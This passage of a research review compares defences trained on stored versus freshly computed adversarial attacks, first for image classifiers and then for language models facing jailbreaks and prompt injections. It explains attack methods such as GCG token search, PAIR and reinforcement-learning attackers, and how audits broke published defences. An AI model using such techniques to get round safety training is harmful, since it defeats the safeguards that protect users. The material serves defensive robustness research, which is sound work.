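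The average scores don't show most of the damage. Dividing the winner's raw score by its final score shows that 145 attacks were counted, so any single attack could lower a defence's average by at most 0.7 points. Many of these attacks were weak, especially those that aimed for a particular wrong answer. A real attacker would pick the strongest attack. Ranking the defences by their worst attack gives a very different order, and the best defence by that measure came 24th overall.

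The competition also gives some support to advocates of surrogate training, because the winning defence used a fixed example set. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained its denoisers to remove changes made by 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on several models at once. It placed these denoisers in front of four existing classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained, and averaged their outputs. This worked very well against the typical attack in the contest. The main component of Rafael Moraes's defence was public, but the defence also kept more than half of its accuracy under every attack because the attackers could not see the random changes he had added. A white-box attacker could average over such changes, as in the 2018 audit.

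### How transfer attacks improved

Iterative attacks transferred less well than one-step attacks because they could adapt too closely to their surrogate. The winning team reduced this problem by adding momentum, a running total of past gradients:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

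Here g is the running total, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. The team used μ = 1 and ten steps. Dividing each gradient by its size keeps any one step from dominating the total. Directions that keep raising the loss accumulate, while those that raise it only briefly tend to cancel out. The team also averaged the logits of its eight surrogates and attacked the average, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another model.

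Within months, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) improved on the winning attack. Its method combines momentum with random transformations of the image during the attack, so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. The competition's top three defences and three baseline models averaged 27.0% accuracy against this method, compared with 33.6% against the winning attack (converted from success rates).

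In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper about these developments. The best transfer attack by then gave extra weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. It reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22% at ε = 16/255. In their original tests, the same model's accuracy was 73.0% under the worst of 20 transfer attacks at almost the same budget. The two tests may have used different images, but that can't explain a difference of 51 points.

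A fixed example set can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay secret and the attacker never sends a query. The theorem behind ensemble training does not rule this out, because it does not cover much stronger attackers. Better attacks can also lower the measured accuracy of a model trained on fresh adversarial examples, but not below the model's worst-case accuracy, which that training is designed to raise directly.

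According to the note, ensemble training still helps against the newer attacks, but multi-step adversarial training had by then become feasible on ImageNet, and researchers regarded it as the best approach for a fixed type of change, whether or not the weights were secret. Training on examples recomputed from the current weights also won an earlier contest, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which attackers could not see any gradients. Defences returned only labels, and their score was the average size of the smallest change that fooled them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that TRADES, the method it introduced, which trains this way, won with an average 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

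### White-box scores as a guide to transfer robustness

If the floor argument matters in practice, models that do better under white-box attack should usually also do better under transfer attack. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested this in *RobustBlack* on ImageNet at 4/255, using nine defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard. They measured how often an attack changed a model's answer, and the table gives 100% minus that share. These figures are higher than ordinary robust accuracy because images the model already gets wrong mostly do not count against it.

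| Model | White-box AutoAttack | Worst transfer attack, ordinary surrogate | Square (queries only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 49.5% | 97.7% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 56.2% | 97.1% | 84.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial training with heavy data augmentation | 72.0% | 99.0% | 91.1% |
| Swin-L, same method | 74.0% | 98.9% | 91.4% |

The white-box score separates the older models from the newer ones in every column, but it predicts small differences poorly. ResNet-18 does slightly better than ResNet-50 under transfer, and the four models that share the method of the last two rows are nearly tied. Even the oldest defended models resist these transfer attacks well. Under LGV, one of the strongest attacks, an undefended ResNet-50 had 12.6% accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 97.8%.

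One model, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, is an exception to this pattern. It has the best AutoAttack result of the nine, but it does worse than models with standard adversarial training against seven of the attacks that lack access to the weights. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary half is vulnerable to examples from ordinary surrogates. This result is consistent with the floor argument, which gives a lower bound on each model's accuracy but does not rank models under a weaker attack.

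#### Robust models as surrogates

The transfer results in the table depend on a poor choice of surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues gave attackers robust surrogates, attacks on robust targets improved by 6.4 points on average. BASES, which attacks several surrogates and uses queries to adjust the weight of each, reduced Swin-L from 98.7% to 87.5%. That is still well above the 74.0% under AutoAttack, as expected from the floor argument.

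*Defense That Attacks* found a much larger effect at a budget of 16/255. The study used four small surrogates and eight larger targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images:

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

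A defender who tested only with ordinary surrogates would measure the robust targets' accuracy at 48.1%, but other surrogates can reduce it to 13.2%. The true worst case is probably lower, because training used a budget of only 2/255 and 20-step PGD on the targets' own weights had already reduced their accuracy to between 6% and 13% at 5/255. The study's explanation is that robust networks rely on large, meaningful parts of an image, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary ones rely more on texture. Since different robust networks use the same parts, a change that hides those parts from one also affects the others.

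The two studies disagree about undefended targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust surrogates worked about 6 points better against these targets, while Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates worked 35 points worse on average. Their surrogates were among the most robust available, whereas those in *Defense That Attacks* were trained at 2/255, which gives only mild robustness. The attack budgets also differed by a factor of four. A mildly robust surrogate may be the best general choice, but neither study varied robustness while holding everything else constant.

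Defenders who store examples have difficulty in practice because attackers' surrogates keep changing. Each newly published robust model is a better tool for attacking other robust models, just as the released ensemble-trained networks were in 2017. New attack methods keep appearing too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, cites transfer attacks from most years between 2018 and 2024, along with a 2025 systematisation that proposes guidelines for evaluating them.

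#### How strong are transfer attacks today?

Researchers disagree about how easy it is to attack a model without its weights. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* presents a short algorithm that uses a surrogate's gradients to decide which queries to send, on the assumption that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions. Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, tested attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries. Their 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet included different pairings of surrogate and target and some robust targets. Methods that had looked strong in their original papers did not perform as well in the harder settings, and the queries helped little or not at all.

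Commercial services may be even harder to attack. Papers claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks. This supports the advocates' argument that white-box results exaggerate the everyday danger. It gives less support to training on surrogate examples, because the defended models that resisted transfer well in the tests by Djilani and colleagues got their robustness mainly from fresh adversarial training.

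## Language models trained on stored attack prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is text in a web page, an email or other data that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. To make models resist both, developers often train them on a fixed set of stored prompts that people wrote or researchers produced using other models.

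Papers on language models usually report how often an attack succeeds. Robust accuracy here is 100% minus that rate.

### Searching over words instead of pixel values

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but has to replace a token with a different one, so a gradient can only suggest which replacements to try. The best-known attack of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), producing one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Fresh adversarial training would need new prompts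 at every step, so reusing stored ones is an obvious way to save computation.

### No agreed budget

In image research, ε limits the size of the attacker's changes. Nobody checks a chatbot's input by eye, so Jain and colleagues see little value in making text attacks invisible. Without a limit on the size of changes, only the model's maximum input length restricts the attacker, so they propose limiting the number of model evaluations. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly measures how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time.

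Longer attack strings do not always make a text attack stronger. An attack on an image model can use gradients to search a larger range without extra computation, but longer strings give a text attacker far more combinations to search with the same number of tries. In one test by Jain and colleagues, robust accuracy was 48% against strings of 10 tokens and 68% against strings of 20. In an image model, a result like this would suggest gradient masking.

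A successful attack is also harder to define. An image has one correct label, but whether an answer is harmful is a judgement, which researchers often leave to another model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that such ambiguities make robustness much harder to assess than in image classification.

Gradient attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no special defence. Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training, kept 68.2% accuracy under GCG in tests by Mazeika and colleagues, whereas an ordinary image classifier usually drops to almost zero under an iterative attack. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a clearer case, in which the best text attacks of the time failed to find adversarial inputs that the researchers knew existed. The earlier four-cell comparison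 of transfer and white-box results depends on a gradient attack that works on undefended models, so with text, a high white-box score may only mean that the search was too weak.

### From a fixed set to a changing one

#### Human-written prompts

GCG took too much computation for Jain and colleagues to run during training, so they used harmful prompts that people had written to test an earlier model. They mixed these into the training data of LLaMA 7B at a rate of 20%, with a refusal as the correct answer. They then tested the model on harmful requests with attack strings that GCG had computed on two other models, Vicuna and Guanaco.

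Robust accuracy was 4% both with and without the stored prompts. An already fine-tuned model reached 5% after 500 more training steps on the mixture. Masking cannot explain such low scores, but they don't clearly show a coverage gap either, because training had barely taught the three models to refuse. Even without an attack, they refused only 5%, 6% and 11% of harmful requests.

#### A pool that follows the model

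Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, a training method that keeps and continually updates a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, it takes eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five steps of GCG on the current weights, and trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool. R2D2 spreads the computation for each attack over many versions of the model, as ATTA does by carrying image perturbations from one epoch to the next.

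Training took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Producing eight new prompts from scratch at each of the 500 steps would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours, at 20 minutes per prompt. The finished model kept 94.1% accuracy under GCG, compared with 68.2% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Its gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model writes the prompts.

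#### Perturbing embeddings

A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can change gradually, like pixel values. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) therefore attack the embeddings during training. Each attack takes ten gradient steps, computed with the current weights, and keeps every embedding within a small distance of its original value. An attack needs 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

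They tested the finished models with text attacks on 40 harmful requests:

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Ordinary | 25% | 12.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 100% | 40% |
| Zephyr 7B | Embedding attacks | 95% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 12.5% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | Embedding attacks | 82.5% | 22.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Ordinary | 75% | 60% |
| Phi-3-mini | Embedding attacks | 95% | 60% |
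| Phi-3-mini | Embedding attacks, different loss | 100% | 100% |

With only 40 requests, even a score of 100% is compatible with a true value of about 91%. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for R2D2 under PAIR, 60% in the text and 40% in the table. R2D2 also answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones.

A gap in the training prompts is a more likely explanation for PAIR's success against R2D2 than gradient masking, though these results don't rule out masking under GCG as well. PAIR did more damage to R2D2 than GCG did, even though only GCG uses gradients. That would suggest masking if both attacks chose from the same permitted changes, but GCG adds a short string to the request, while PAIR rewrites the whole request. PAIR also did more damage than GCG to the ordinary Zephyr model, which had no defence that could mask its gradients.

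Xhonneux and colleagues checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the embedding attack. The unlimited attack broke every model they tried it on, so the gradients still led to harmful answers. This is good evidence against masking under embedding attacks, but a search over real tokens can fail even when those gradients are useful.

They also confirmed that the attacks were responsible for the gains. Training Gemma 2B with the same loss but no attacks raised its robust accuracy under GCG by only 2.5 points, while training with ten-step attacks raised it by 52.5 points and training with one-step attacks by 62.5. One-step training often masks gradients in image models, and GCG was the only attack used in this test, so the extra ten points may not reflect greater robustness.

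Later methods combine the two kinds of attack. One of them, MixAT, adds some text attacks to embedding-based training and takes about as long to run, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Weak searches and misleading gradients

Circuit Breakers, a defence from 2024, uses a stored set of harmful prompts to train a model to redirect its internal activity when given similar ones. Its designers reported 84.3% and 90.4% robust accuracy for two models under an embedding attack. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reduced both figures to 0% by tuning the same kind of attack better and checking several answers instead of one. The improved attack still followed the model's gradients, so the main problem was that the original attack was too weak, not gradient masking. However, it also reduced three models without this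 defence to 0%, so the result is only weak evidence of whether Circuit Breakers helps against text attacks.

The cause is less clear for StruQ and SecAlign, which train models on stored prompt injections. Their designers reported 96% and 100% robust accuracy under GCG. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) adapted GCG to the two defences. The adapted attack lowered robust accuracy on one benchmark by about 20 points more than the existing version did.

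*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) compared standard GCG with a version that also uses saved checkpoints of the model. The newer defences looked robust under standard GCG, but the checkpoint-based search found significant weaknesses. Standard GCG was allowed just as many steps, so a shortage of steps cannot explain its failure. The finished model's gradients may have misled it, as happens with image models that are easier to attack through their earlier checkpoints. The search may also have become stuck among poor combinations of tokens, which can happen even when the gradients are good. The comparison cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

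### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent audit. It tested 12 defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and allowed the attackers a large amount of computation. Robust accuracy fell below 10% for most of the defences, although it was originally reported as almost 100% for the majority.

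Three of the 12 train the model itself on attacks prepared in advance:

| Defence | Training attacks | Earlier result | Result in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Prompt injections | 96% (GCG) | 0% (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injections | 98% (stored attacks) | 4% (automated search) |
| Circuit Breakers | Harmful prompts | 84.3% and 90.4% (embedding attack) | 0% (reinforcement learning) |

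MetaSecAlign's result resembles that of PubDef, the image defence that resisted stored transfer attacks but not PGD on its own weights. The attack on MetaSecAlign proves that training missed some successful attacks, but because it did not use gradients, it does not prove that a gradient attack would find them.

The evidence on RPO is better. This defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a protective prompt optimised against earlier attacks. A gradient attack reduced its robust accuracy to 4%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Since the gradient attack succeeded nearly as often, RPO failed because its optimisation didn't cover these attacks, not because it masked gradients.

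Separate detectors trained on known attacks did little better. Protect AI and PromptGuard stopped fewer than 10% of attacks from the automated search, and PIGuard stopped 29%. Even a defence that stops attacks from the automated search may still fail against people. On a selection of scenarios where the search succeeded 69% of the time, human testers as a group succeeded in every one.

Nasr and colleagues blame the fixed training sets, the same explanation given in image research. Their results fit this explanation but do not rule out others, because they did not retrain any of the defences with fresh attacks, and the stronger tests also changed the type of attack and the effort put into it.

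### Stored and fresh attacks compared

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. A defender trained against static attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks but did not generalise to other benchmarks. A second defender trained alongside an attacker, so the attacks changed as the defender improved. It started off worse but ended up substantially more robust.

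#### The same defence under both tests

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two methods of training models on 500 stored prompt injections and 500 harmless prompts. BCT trains a model to answer an attacked prompt as the original model answered the clean version. ACT trains a model so that its internal activity, just before it starts to answer, matches its activity on the clean prompt.

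They tested each model on stored attacks, then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against that particular model:

| Model | Training | Stored attacks | Fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No defence | 35.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 97.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ACT | 99.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No defence | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BCT | 72.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ACT | 60.7% | 63.0% |

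The columns count success differently, because the stored figures are averages over single attacks, while the fresh attacker had eight tries at each case and needed only one success. For BCT on Qwen3-8B, stored attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, so eight tries at that rate could lower robust accuracy to 80% at worst. Most of the fall to 5.6% is therefore not due to the difference in counting.

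In the last row, the fresh attacker did slightly less damage with eight tries than the average stored attack. An attacker could do at least that well by reusing stored prompts, so the search was too weak on this model and 63.0% overstates its robustness. On a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, both methods scored above 96% on stored attacks and below 4% against the fresh attacker.

Training on stored prompts worked much better against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 stored jailbreaks, made with PAIR or taken from published collections. With ACT, Qwen3-8B had 100% robust accuracy against both stored jailbreaks and a fresh attacker with 40 tries per request. The same kind of attacker reduced the undefended model to 0%, so the attacker was not weak in general.

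There are still signs that the attacker's search was weak. With BCT, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 49.0% on stored jailbreaks but 64% against the fresh attacker. The jailbreak attacker had trained on only about 1,800 attempts, compared with 19,200 for the prompt injection attacker. Shah and colleagues did not run a white-box gradient attack and acknowledge that one might succeed.

#### Fresh answers to stored prompts

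A model can also train on stored prompts while producing new answers to them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), using 100 harmful requests with published jailbreak versions. BCT trained on answers prepared in advance. Their own method, OPCT, had the model answer each jailbreak at every step, then adjusted it towards the answers the original model would give to the direct request.

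On stored jailbreaks, both methods scored between 96% and 100% on all three models tested. Against a fresh attacker, OPCT scored 100% on Qwen3-4B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, while BCT scored about 88% and 96%. The paper is inconsistent about BCT's average, giving 87% in the summary and 95% in the results. Whichever average is right, the way a model trains on a fixed set affects how well it generalises, since both methods used the same stored prompts. BCT also reduced the third model, GPT-OSS-20B, to single-digit scores on three tests of general ability, so that model's resistance to jailbreaks has little practical value.

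The two studies also show how much a fresh score depends on the attacker and judge. Shah and colleagues measured 70% for BCT on Qwen3-8B, while Han and colleagues measured about 96%. Both groups trained their attackers from the same language model by reinforcement learning and used about 100 stored jailbreaks for the defence. They trained the defences separately and used different models to judge the answers, so the 26-point difference could come from the defence, the attacker or the judge.
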